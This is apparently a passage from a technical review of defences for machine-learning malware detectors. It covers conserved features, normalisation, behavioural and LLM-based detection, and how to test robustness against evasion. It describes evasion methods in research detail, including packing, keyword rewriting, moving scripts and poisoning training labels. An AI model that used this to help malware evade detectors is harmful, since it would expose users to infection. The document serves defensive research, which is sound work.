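A simpler method, shown in the last two rows, did better than ERDALT. The researchers discarded every feature whose value had fallen in any of the altered samples and trained ordinary classifiers on the rest. None of the 200 files evaded either classifier, and both had a higher ROC AUC than ERDALT. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the more accurate one. Adversarial training without ERDALT also compared well, with about 95% robustness and a ROC AUC of 97.6% for the best models. ERDALT's advantage is that it can combine features that the simpler method would discard, but doing so showed no benefit against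 these attacks.

The experiment provides little evidence about rewriting. Gimenez and colleagues do not name the eight attacks they took from the public software package secml-malware, so their results do not establish whether any of the attacks removed incriminating content. They report that the altered samples had lower values for byte and string features, but adding content could have lowered them on its own.

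They also don't report a separate test of call substitution, the change that ERDALT's design handles best. A direct test would replace functions in working malware and include pairs of functions absent from the training samples. Without such a test, the 96.0% measures only resistance to the attacks in that package, and the case for protection against substitution depends on Proposition 3 and its assumptions.

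## Relying on what the malicious behaviour cannot do without

Adversarial training and ERDALT both depend on the defender knowing which changes an attacker will make. The defender can instead identify what the attacker has to keep. A PDF that attacks its reader with a script has to contain the script somewhere, and ransomware has to read and overwrite files. If a verdict depends on evidence like this, an attacker who removes the evidence also disables the malware.

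### Finding the features malware needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it on its own breaks the malicious behaviour. They found such features in PDFs by trial and error:

1. Delete one object from a malicious document and open the result in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. If the malicious behaviour still occurs, the document doesn't need that object.
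2. If the behaviour has stopped, put an object from a benign document in the same place and test again. The feature counts as conserved only if the malware still fails.
3. Repeat this for every object in a set of malicious documents and merge the results. Documents can disagree, so drop a feature if the documents that don't need it outnumber those that do by at least three to one.

One of their test classifiers, SL2013, records which of 6,087 paths through the object tree a PDF contains. The procedure identified eight of them as conserved. Four involve JavaScript, the language of the scripts. Another is the path to the document's pages, which benign PDFs also have, so a conserved feature is not necessarily a sign of malice.

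Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues made a classifier choose the eight most useful paths, only three were conserved. Malware authors are often careless about details such as the author field, so these details predict malware well, but attackers can easily change them.

EvadeML, the automated search that deletes, inserts and replaces objects, failed on all 100 test documents against a classifier that used only the eight conserved features. But at a false positive rate of 4%, that classifier missed 11% of unaltered malware, so the defender needs the other features as well.

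### Training with the conserved features held fixed

Tong and colleagues kept all the features and used the conserved ones to restrict adversarial training. For each malicious feature list $x_M$, their program searches for an altered list $x$ that minimises

$$f(x) + \lambda \lVert x - x_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every } i \in S$$

where $f$ is the malware score, $\lambda$ sets the cost of each change and $S$ is the set of conserved features. The altered lists then become training samples.

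Without the restriction, the search can delete the script itself, and the defender then trains the classifier to flag a harmless document. This may be why the restricted version also made fewer mistakes on unaltered files.

The table shows the share of the 100 test documents that each classifier still detected after an EvadeML attack. Hidost is a later version of SL2013, and PDFRate uses a document's content and metadata.

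| Classifier | No retraining | Altered feature lists | Altered lists, conserved features fixed | Working documents from EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate with yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Retraining on EvadeML's documents looks about as good as training with conserved features, but the test used the same attack as the retraining. Against MalGAN, which only adds features, most of the classifiers retrained this way detected none of the documents, while those trained with conserved features still detected all of them.

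### Whether a conserved feature survives a new kind of edit

The procedure changes one feature at a time, while an attacker can change several together. The eight features for SL2013 include two places where a PDF can keep a script that runs automatically. Both count as conserved because deleting the script from either place breaks the documents that use it, but an attacker could move the script from one to the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues defeated the monotonic PDF classifier with this kind of move. A feature that records a script in either place would still detect it after the move, but would miss an attack that doesn't use JavaScript. In the test data, 14% of malicious documents had no JavaScript.

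A feature can also disappear while the thing it describes stays in the file. The same PDF keyword can be written in more than one way, but PDFRate's extractor recognised only one. When Tong and colleagues rewrote the keywords, the documents still worked, but the classifier that used only conserved features detected none of them. Another attack put malicious scripts into benign documents, on paths too rare for SL2013 and Hidost to record.

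The version of PDFRate that combined conserved features with retraining still detected 98% of the documents with rewritten keywords, presumably because it had learned to use other evidence too. But the attack targeted only the keywords, and an attacker who also adapted to the rest of the classifier might do much better.

Detection also depends on which features the defender treats as conserved. Tong and colleagues tried treating only the features that involve JavaScript as conserved, as an expert might. This raised detection under EvadeML to 100% for SL2013 but only to 53% for Hidost. Which features are conserved depends on the extractor and the edits an attacker can make, so a defender should identify them by testing and repeat the test when either changes.

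### Converting files to a standard form

The keyword attack has a simple remedy. If the defender converts every keyword to one spelling before extracting features, rewriting the keywords has no effect. This is normalisation, and defenders can apply it to much larger differences:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | a packed program | the code that the program restores when it runs | unknown packers, and programs that restore only part of their code or stop when observed |
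| Resolving indirect calls | code that looks up a function while running | the name of the function | names that the program decrypts or receives from outside |
| Merging equivalents | different code for the same job | one standard version | equivalents that nobody listed |

Unpacking matters most, because packing is the attacker's easiest way to remove many features at once. If the packer is known, a tool can unpack the program without running it. Otherwise, the defender runs the program and copies its code from memory once the program has unpacked itself. If Vitale and colleagues' higher estimate of packing is right, tools for known packers would leave about half of their Windows malware samples packed.

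Resolving indirect calls also works less well on malware, where it matters most. Dong and colleagues recovered a much smaller share of the hidden function names in malware than in Google Play apps.

Merging equivalent features helps only against attackers who replace one equivalent with another. Hidost merges paths with the same or similar meaning, which is one reason it needs only 961 features, and its designers hoped this would make evasion harder. Yet without retraining, it detected even fewer of the EvadeML documents than SL2013 did. EvadeML deletes and inserts whole objects, and merging paths does not undo those changes. ERDALT learns which features to merge, but it likewise covers only the equivalent pairs in its samples.

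Abusnaina and colleagues tested a more modest normalisation on Windows programs. They cut off data appended after the last section, stripped header and debugging information that a program doesn't need to run, and set the unused bytes between sections to a fixed value. The table shows the share of malware that decision trees using EMBER features detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Normalisation | No attack | Header information removed | Bytes appended | Benign section added |
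|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 30.7% |
| Appended data removed | 50.6% | 6.5% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| All three steps | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% |

The initial detection rate is low partly because Abusnaina and colleagues removed near-duplicates and tested only on malware newer than the training data. Removing appended data cancelled the appending attack but lowered the detection rate by about four percentage points. The full procedure also cancelled the header attack, but it more than halved the detection rate when there was no attack. Most of that loss came from stripping, which removes information that attackers can easily change but often leave unchanged.

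The third step did not work as intended. Randomising the unused bytes between sections should not have changed the fully normalised classifier's input, but when an attacker did this, the classifier's detection rate fell to 5.7%. Some malware keeps parts it needs in appended data, so the defender should also analyse that data separately before discarding it.

Language models can now help simplify obfuscated code. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested them on approximate source code that a decompiler had reconstructed from malicious programs. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1 reduced a standard measure of code complexity by about 60% and untangled misleading jumps, but it often changed the meaning of code that hid simple calculations inside complicated ones. ChatDEOB, a model trained for this task, preserved meaning best.

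A model that simplifies code for a detector might delete malicious code or invent it, which is dangerous because the output can still be readable. An automatic classifier that receives only the simplified version cannot compare it with the original, as a human analyst could.

### Treating concealment as evidence

If a defender can't recover what a file hides, the hiding may still be useful evidence. A packed program has to contain code that restores the original program, and an app that decrypts its text has to contain the decryption routine.

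Suppose a feature $s$ is 1 if the extractor sees suspicious function calls, and $h$ is 1 if it sees signs of hidden code. An attacker who encrypts the calls changes $s$ from 1 to 0 but $h$ from 0 to 1. The combined feature

$$v = \max(s, h)$$

stays at 1 throughout. Hiding code therefore can't lower $v$, and a monotonic classifier can use it safely, provided that the extractor recognises every method of hiding the attacker might use. The drawback is that $v$ is also 1 for every legitimate program that protects its code.

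How much evidence concealment provides depends on how common it is among malicious and benign files:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid h)}{P(\text{benign} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{malicious})}{P(h \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

In *ViPER*, 76% of malicious files and 73% of benign ones are packed, so learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by only 1.04.

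More specific signs may distinguish malware better. In *Demystifying security and compatibility issues in Android Apps*, Sun (2023) describes HiSenDroid, a static tool that looks for sensitive operations that run only under particular conditions, such as outside a test environment. Sun applied it to thousands of malicious and benign apps and found code written to avoid dynamic analysis. Legitimate developers have many reasons to encrypt code but fewer to read private data only when an app isn't being tested. Sun presents the tool as an aid for analysts, which seems the right use because static tools rely on approximations that cause false alarms, and an analyst can check each result before blocking an app.

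Defenders can also use signs of concealment to decide which files need closer analysis. A legitimate packed program would then take the defender some time to analyse instead of causing a false alarm.

### Watching what the program does

Behavioural detection classifies a program by its actions, such as the files it opens, the processes it starts and the settings it changes. Packing, renaming functions or replacing one loop with another leaves most of these actions unchanged. A program that steals documents by copying them to a server still has to open them, even if the attacker rewrites all of its code.

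This approach looks very successful in laboratory tests. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) also tested it outside the laboratory. They used about a million traces (records of a program's actions) that an antivirus company collected on customers' computers in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The traces came from about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The company's earlier checks had been inconclusive for all of these programs.

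The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on these traces and on others from two commercial sandboxes. The table gives approximate detection rates for the best models at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected | With improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | same sandbox | 95% | not given |
| Sandbox | customers' computers | 17% | 22% |
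| Customers' computers | customers' computers | 49% | 52% |

Even at a 49% detection rate, the classifier would raise roughly 80 false alarms for every 200 detections on the test set of about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to choose their best models.

Kaya and colleagues found several causes for the drop. The first is that antivirus products run quick static checks before behavioural detection, so behavioural detectors receive only the programs that those checks couldn't resolve. When the researchers adjusted the malware in a sandbox test to match this harder mix, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. The 49% therefore doesn't mean that a complete antivirus product misses half of all malware. But the lower figures are the relevant ones here, because malware that has lost its static evidence would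 reach the behavioural detector.

Programs also behave differently on different machines. Related malware tends to leave very similar traces in a sandbox, whereas the same program can leave quite different traces on two customers' computers. Training on traces from both sandboxes together hardly helped. The improved training in the last column brought small gains. It rewarded a model for giving the same verdict on different traces of one program, and corrected for uncertain labels and an unrepresentative mix of programs.

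Some malware detects the sandbox and stops early to hide its behaviour, which leaves a very short trace. The networks trained in sandboxes learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware. This raised their scores in the laboratory, where short traces were real evidence, but misled them on customers' computers, where the malware had no reason to stop.

The traces are more than eight years old, and today's malware and detectors may give different results. The study measured malware as it was, so the traces also provide little evidence about attackers who change their malware's behaviour to fool a classifier. Such an attacker could delay an action, divide it between several programs or surround it with ordinary activity. Some actions are hard to avoid, but legitimate software often performs them too. A backup program reads as many files as malware that steals documents, and an encryption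 tool overwrites files much as ransomware does.

Sandbox analysis is also too slow to use when a user opens an attachment, so the detector on that computer has to classify the program while it runs. By then the infection has begun, and the security product can only try to contain the damage.

### Language models that read code

A language model might recognise what code does even after an attacker changes its names, loops and layout. The model usually reads a decompiler's output and classifies the program as malicious or benign.

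In *Digital Camouflage*, Böke and Torka (2025) ran an early test of how obfuscation affects such models. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded, 40 short functions from ordinary C programs. Half the functions contained a security flaw. The models judged each function before and after a compiler obfuscated it with four techniques, including false branches and more complicated versions of simple instructions.

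The three models together wrongly flagged 21 of 60 safe functions (20 per model) before obfuscation and 42 afterwards. The number of flawed functions they caught rose slightly, from 46 of 60 to 50. Böke and Torka write that obfuscation made the models miss more flaws, but in their results this was true only of ChatGPT-4o, which missed one more. The main effect was an increase in false alarms, which is also the problem with treating concealment as proof of malice.

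The study is a weak guide to malware detection for other reasons too. It used only 40 functions and concerned security flaws rather than malware. The models also received the original source code before the compiled versions, and a malware detector would not have the source code.

*A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the decompiler Ghidra to prepare programs for a language model. It notes that general-purpose models often lack specialised knowledge of malware, and suggests training them further on security data and using a language model as the decompiler. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) combines different decompiled views of a program, which could help when one decompiler misreads a passage.

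*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) reviews several attempts to handle obfuscation. One system, DeCoda, combined code structure with a language model's reasoning and classified over 94% of samples correctly. That figure counts both missed malware and false alarms as errors, so it can't be compared with a detection rate at 1% false positives. The review also found that researchers had not systematically tested whether models can find evidence such as a server's address when the attacker has encrypted it, a gap that matters for removal.

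Future language models will probably handle obfuscated code better than those of 2025, as the results on simplifying code suggest. But if a program downloads its malicious part or receives the decryption key from a server, the model can't read that part from the file, which is the same problem any other static detector has. Language models also have no monotonic guarantee, so an attacker can add harmless code or misleading text that may lead the model to classify the program as benign.

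### Combining several detectors

Since each method fails on different files, antivirus companies use several in sequence. They rarely publish the details, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a comparable system, OBELISK. It has three levels:

1. Signatures flag known malware, and a list of known Windows files clears others. The researchers discarded every signature that raised a false alarm on the training data, which left 236.
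2. Decision trees on EMBER features give each remaining file a probability $p$ of being malicious.
3. An emulator, a program that imitates Windows, runs the file and records its behaviour. A neural network called Nebula classifies the record.

The standard version sends a file to the third level unless the first two have flagged it or cleared it as known. The faster versions use a cutoff $\delta$. They clear a file if $p \le \delta$, flag it if $p \ge 1 - \delta$, and run only the files in between.

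The test set contained 17,495 malicious and 19,809 benign programs. A version with $\delta$ at about 3.7% detected roughly 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and was among the fastest. The standard version averaged at least four seconds per file, around ten times as long as most of the others, because nearly every benign program had to go through the emulator. Preparing and training it took over 100 hours.

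Sending more programs to the third stage helped only under attack. On unaltered files it tended to reduce detection, because Nebula was less accurate than the decision trees. The researchers altered 700 malicious programs by adding benign sections or appending bytes, assuming four levels of attacker knowledge about the first two stages. The standard version was the most robust in almost every case. An intermediate version with $\delta$ at about 0.3% detected fewer of the altered files than the standard version, but the average drop was less than 10%.

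The cutoff explains much of the difference. To get past a fast version, an attacker only has to push $p$ below $\delta$, because the file then never reaches the behavioural level. In the standard version, a low $p$ isn't enough to clear a file, so the attacker has to evade every level, as under Incer and colleagues' rule for combining classifiers.

The behavioural level, the third and last line of defence, helped only when the researchers trained it on all 67,611 available records. In the fastest version, which used 3,373 records, it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two levels.

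Signatures contributed more, but only while they stayed secret. In the standard version, they stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Since these attacks only add content, much of the drop probably comes from signatures that had matched the added material rather than the original malware.

For the same reason, OBELISK's results don't show how well a combined system resists removal. None of the attacks deleted or rewrote anything, and none targeted the behavioural level. Ponte and colleagues write that their data includes packed files, but they did not measure how packing affected detection. They also left out files the system could not process. A deployed product has to classify those files too, and labelling them benign would give attackers a reason to make their malware fail in the emulator.

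Removal would make the cutoff more dangerous, because an attacker who hides the static evidence may lower $p$ enough for the file to skip the emulator. A defender could prevent this by sending every file with signs of hidden code to the behavioural level, whatever its static score. Legitimate packed programs would then wait about eight seconds for emulation, and the behavioural detector would still have to recognise the malware once it runs.

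## Testing detectors against removal and rewriting

The attacks on OBELISK only added content, and many other published tests also leave out removal. To measure robustness to removal, a defender has to alter malware in ways that remove evidence, check that the altered malware still works, and count the results consistently.

### EXE-Bench's robustness curve

EXE-Bench, from July 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of Windows detectors. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs. One was the set of EMBER trees, five were neural networks that read raw bytes, and 24 were certified versions of four of those networks.

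They then altered malware by different amounts and measured how detection changed with the edit distance $\varepsilon$, counted in bytes:

$$D(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{altered files within } \varepsilon \text{ edits that the detector still flags}}{\text{all altered files within } \varepsilon \text{ edits}}$$

The robustness score is the area under this curve divided by the largest edit distance in the benchmark, so a detector that flags every altered file scores 1. The published formula for the curve divides by the number of all altered files, whatever their edit distance. That would make the curve rise as the attacker makes more edits, so the researchers probably intended the version above.

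| Detector | Type | F1 without attack | Robustness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | features | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN | raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN with fixed-size pieces | certified | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN with random deletion | certified | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| MalConv | raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| MalConv with random deletion | certified | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
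| ResNet18 | raw bytes as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

The overall score averages robustness, F1 on the test files, F1 on newer programs, and speed. Speed has a large effect on the ranking. Without it, BBDNN with random deletion would rise from 22nd place to 4th.

Ponte and colleagues attribute the success of the EMBER trees to the expert knowledge in their features. BBDNN may be robust because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so content that an attacker inserts after that point has no effect on it. Its certified versions did worse, possibly because the inserted benign content led to some benign votes.

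### Which edits the score covers

EXE-Bench used three kinds of edit. One overwrites an obsolete header that Windows programs keep for compatibility with DOS. Another inserts up to 4,096 bytes before the first section, and the third inserts whole sections copied from benign programs. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times.

All the original content stays in the file except the obsolete header. The attacks did not remove imports, encrypt text, replace instructions or pack programs, and the researchers excluded malware that was already packed. A high score is therefore evidence of resistance to added content, not to removal.

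The area under the curve also gives little weight to small edits. Suppose the largest edit distance is 4 million bytes. Detector A flags every file altered by up to 40,000 edits and half of those altered more, while detector B flags 60% at every distance. A scores 0.505 and B scores 0.60, although A catches every file with small changes, such as a replaced server address or a few renamed functions.

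The researchers tested the certified detectors differently from the ordinary ones. Attacking the certified detectors directly took too much computing, so the researchers reused files altered to fool other detectors, which probably made the test easier to pass. They also set the ordinary detectors to a 1% false positive rate but used majority vote for the certified ones.

A defender could adapt the benchmark to removal, because edit distance also counts deletions, and Ponte and colleagues designed the score so that new attacks can be added. A separate curve for each kind of edit, with detection rates at a few small distances, would be more informative than a single area under the curve.

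### Counting successful attacks

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and the defender alters those 900. If the detector classifies 90 of the altered versions as benign, the attack success rate is 10%.

Now suppose 30 of the 90 no longer work. Broken malware is harmless, so the attack succeeded on only 60 files:

$$\frac{90 - 30}{900} = 6.7\%$$

The denominator stays at 900 because the attacker tried to alter all of those files and failed on the 30 that broke. In total, 160 working malicious files get past the detector: the 60 altered ones and the 100 it missed from the start.

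The corrected rate may still underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because such an attacker would notice that a file was broken and try another change. EvadeML imitates this by checking behaviour during its search. If the defender checks only at the end, the 6.7% rate applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack might succeed more often.

Files that the attack software cannot process need a separate count. If the software crashes on 200 of the 900 files and succeeds on 60, leaving out the crashes raises the success rate from 6.7% (60/900) to 8.6% (60/700). Pierazzi and colleagues left out crashes in this way when they reported a 100% success rate.

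A high evasion rate can also include malware that the detector missed before it was altered. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, report that 98.35% of one set of 44,347 altered files evaded an EMBER classifier. The classifier had detected only 42.1% of the source collection, and the set includes altered versions of files it had missed. The 98.35% is therefore not an attack success rate, but users can calculate one from the published scores.

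### Checking that the malware still works

To check an altered program, researchers usually run it and the original and compare what they observe. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), the paper that introduced MalGuise, compares the sequences of Windows functions that the two programs call:

$$d = \frac{\text{edit distance between the two sequences}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

Malware can behave differently each time it runs, so the researchers ran every original twice and measured the distance between the two runs. They set a cutoff so that 99.5% of these distances fell within it. They counted an altered file as working if its distance from the original was below the cutoff.

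In a check of a random tenth of the files that had evaded detection, about 92% to 93% of MalGuise's files still worked, compared with 39% to 51% for an earlier attack that rewrote code throughout the file. Counting only working files would therefore cut the earlier attack's success rate by about half or more but hardly change MalGuise's.

*PhantomCall* (2026) uses the same method to check an attack that reroutes a program's calls and adds functions that do nothing useful. Of 1,706 altered files, 147 failed. In attacks on two of the three detectors, the most common cause was that the malware reads data from the end of its own file, and the attack had moved that data.

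The share of working files also depended on the detector under attack. It was 86% for MalConv at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 97% for SAFE+GNN at a rate of 1%. SAFE+GNN classifies programs by how their functions call each other. The attack had a 100% success rate against MalConv at the 0.1% setting, so if the 86% holds for all the evading files, the corrected success rate is about 86%. Uncorrected rates can therefore make one detector look weaker than another partly because more of the files that evaded it were broken.

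A single distance cutoff for all malware can be too lenient. Suppose the cutoff is set at 0.40 to allow for the most erratic programs. A more predictable program makes 100 calls, and the last 30 send stolen documents to a server. If an altered version crashes just before those 30 calls, its distance from the original is 0.30, so it counts as working even though it steals nothing. The check should therefore also test for the specific harmful action, such as the attempt to send the documents.

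In the OBELISK paper, Ponte and colleagues note that sandboxes limit running time and that one run follows only some of a program's possible paths. If 15 of the 60 apparently working files in the example had lost a function that the test never triggered, the attack's true success rate would be 5%. An incomplete check like this makes the detector look weaker than it is.

A check that is too strict rejects working malware over random differences between runs. Repeating the runs helps. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on behavioural detectors, ran each original and altered program five times and found the behaviour preserved in 89% of cases. For Android apps, a defender can compare log messages as well as function calls, as Scano and colleagues did.

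Checking only a sample adds uncertainty. If the defender in the example tested nine of the 90 evading files and found three broken, the best estimate would still be 6.7%. But with so few files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker had to do. Researchers measure this effort in several units:

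| Unit | What counts as one | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | one byte inserted, deleted or replaced | packing changes most of a file in one automated step |
| Features | one changed entry in the feature list | encrypting an app's code can remove many at once |
| Subtrees | one changed branch of a PDF's object tree | branches differ greatly in size |
| Transformations | one use of an editing operation | some operations take much more skill than others |
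| Queries | one file submitted to the detector | an attacker with a copy of the detector can query it freely |
| Labour | an hour of work or computing time | the time depends on skill, tools and access to source code |

Detectors can rank in opposite orders of robustness depending on the unit used to measure the attacker's changes. Suppose evading detector A takes six manual edits that change 60 bytes in total, while evading detector B takes one run of a packer that changes 200,000 bytes. B looks more than 3,000 times as robust if we count bytes, but A is six times as robust if we count transformations, and evading A also takes the attacker more work.

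*PhantomCall* reports similarly conflicting results from training detectors on altered files and attacking them again. The training reduced the attack success rate far more for SAFE+GNN (from 85.0% to 26.3%) than for MalConv (from 99.9% to 81.0%). But successful attacks on SAFE+GNN took no more changes or time than before, while those on MalConv took two to three times as many changed calls.

The labour an attack requires is probably closest to what deters an attacker, but it is also the hardest kind of effort to measure. A defender can at least report the number of transformations, the computing time, and whether the attacker needs the source code. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* distinguishes between attacks that need the source code and those that don't.

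### A competition that allows removal

The 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, organised by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, allowed attacks that remove features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), a paper on the detector that won one of the three tracks, includes the competition's rules.

In one track, the attack changed lists of Drebin features. It could add or remove up to 100 entries, though it could only add features of certain types. In another track, the attack edited real apps, for instance by adding a permission or obfuscating a component's name. Detectors in both tracks were allowed to flag at most 1% of 5,000 benign apps. The table shows the share of 1,250 malicious apps that each detector caught.

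| Detector | No attack | 25 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Edited apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

Sec-SVM did better than C-PCT, a neural network designed for regular updates, when the attack changed feature lists. But when the attack edited the apps themselves, C-PCT detected three times as much malware as Sec-SVM. The edits to the apps probably changed different features than the attack on feature lists did, so a ranking based on feature lists may not hold for working apps.

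DeepTrust runs neural networks in sequence and moves to the next when one's confidence is too low. An attacker who sees only the final score can't tell which network produced it, which makes the search harder. The competition used the same search method against every detector, so the 77.7% may not hold against an attack designed for this sequence. DeepTrust was also not an official entry in the track with edited apps.

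The competition comes closer to testing removal than EXE-Bench does, but its published results combine additions and removals, so they don't show how much of the damage came from removal. The attack on real apps also kept any edit that could be applied without corrupting the app or causing build errors, and this check doesn't establish that the malicious behaviour survived.

### What a sound test reports

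Results are best reported for each kind of change first, because an average can hide the one that evades the detector. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) reports results for five kinds of change, including packing. The accuracy of one detector it tests, Ratafia, which uses processor measurements, fell to about 65% on one type of ransomware when the changes added delays and reordered system calls.

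The defender should also confirm that the changes affect the features, which the rewriting in the experiment by Giri and colleagues barely did.

The next test uses transformations that the detector did not see in training. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, reports that adversarial training made a detector up to 2.5 times as robust, but it used the same transformations for training and testing. Testing on the same transformations isn't enough, because protection against one attack carried over poorly to others in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

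Tests should also use attacks that suit the defence. PAD-SMA, an Android malware detector, had limited 15 earlier attacks to success rates below 16.55%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) retested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. Their own attack succeeded on 94.56% of malware when allowed unlimited changes, and on 36.34% when allowed fewer than ten.

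The earlier attacks were weak partly because they searched with fractional values and then rounded them to the ones and zeros of a feature list. Even against an undefended network, one such attack succeeded on at most 49.45% of malware with older rounding methods. Better rounding raised its success rate to 100%. These experiments changed only feature lists, so the 94.56% may not apply to working apps, but it shows that the earlier tests greatly overstated PAD-SMA's robustness.

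Evaluations need to count false positives separately for benign software that is obfuscated or packed. In *PhantomCall*, two packers let no more than 3.76% of malware evade MalConv and MalGraph, a detector that analyses program structure. The paper concludes that packing doesn't work against learned classifiers. But a classifier that treats packing as a sign of malware would produce the same result, and it would also flag legitimate packed programs.

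Rules that look for traces of a particular attack can have the same problem. One rule for detecting MalGuise caught 96.91% of its altered files but also flagged 52.16% of benign programs, according to *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. A rule for PhantomCall caught 99.9% of its altered files and flagged only 0.1% of benign programs. But when the researchers changed how the added functions call each other, the rule caught only 10.5%.

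All detectors should be compared at the same low false positive rate. In the Android competition, one of DeepTrust's networks, used alone, detected 47.0% of malware after 25 feature changes, more than the full system's 43.3%. But it flagged 1.7% of benign apps, which was over the limit. PhantomCall's success rate against SAFE+GNN also depended on the threshold, falling from 97.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1% to 85.0% at 1%.

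Finally, the altered malware should be newer than the training data. The Android competition trained detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019 and based its attacks on apps from 2020 to 2022. EXE-Bench measured performance on newer programs separately, but its attacks used malware from the same period as the training data. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the detectors.

### Handling altered malware safely

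A defender should run altered malware only on isolated machines that hold no real data and can be restored after each run. Isolation can hide behaviour, though, because some malware downloads its harmful part or waits for instructions from a server. The defender can imitate that server inside the test network instead of connecting the malware to the internet.

Public scanning services are convenient for testing, but their results change over time. Dell'Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging antivirus against elusive Android malware over time*, repeated the same tests on hidden malware at five intervals and found that antivirus products adapted quickly. Some then flagged even the original, harmless app. A test should therefore record the date of each scan and include the harmless original.

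Researchers disagree about releasing altered samples publicly. Pierazzi and colleagues shared their code and data with other researchers through a private repository. Košťál and Jureček published nearly 78,000 altered Windows files to support research on defences. Public release makes results easier to reproduce but gives attackers malware that already evades at least one classifier. Publishing the results for each transformation and giving the files only to vetted researchers would preserve much of the benefit with less risk.

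Altered samples can also harm the defender's classifier if they enter its training data with the wrong label. In one of Košťál and Jureček's experiments, altered malware labelled benign raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%, although it made up only 0.5% of the training data. Test files therefore need permanent labels and storage separate from the data the defender collects for training.
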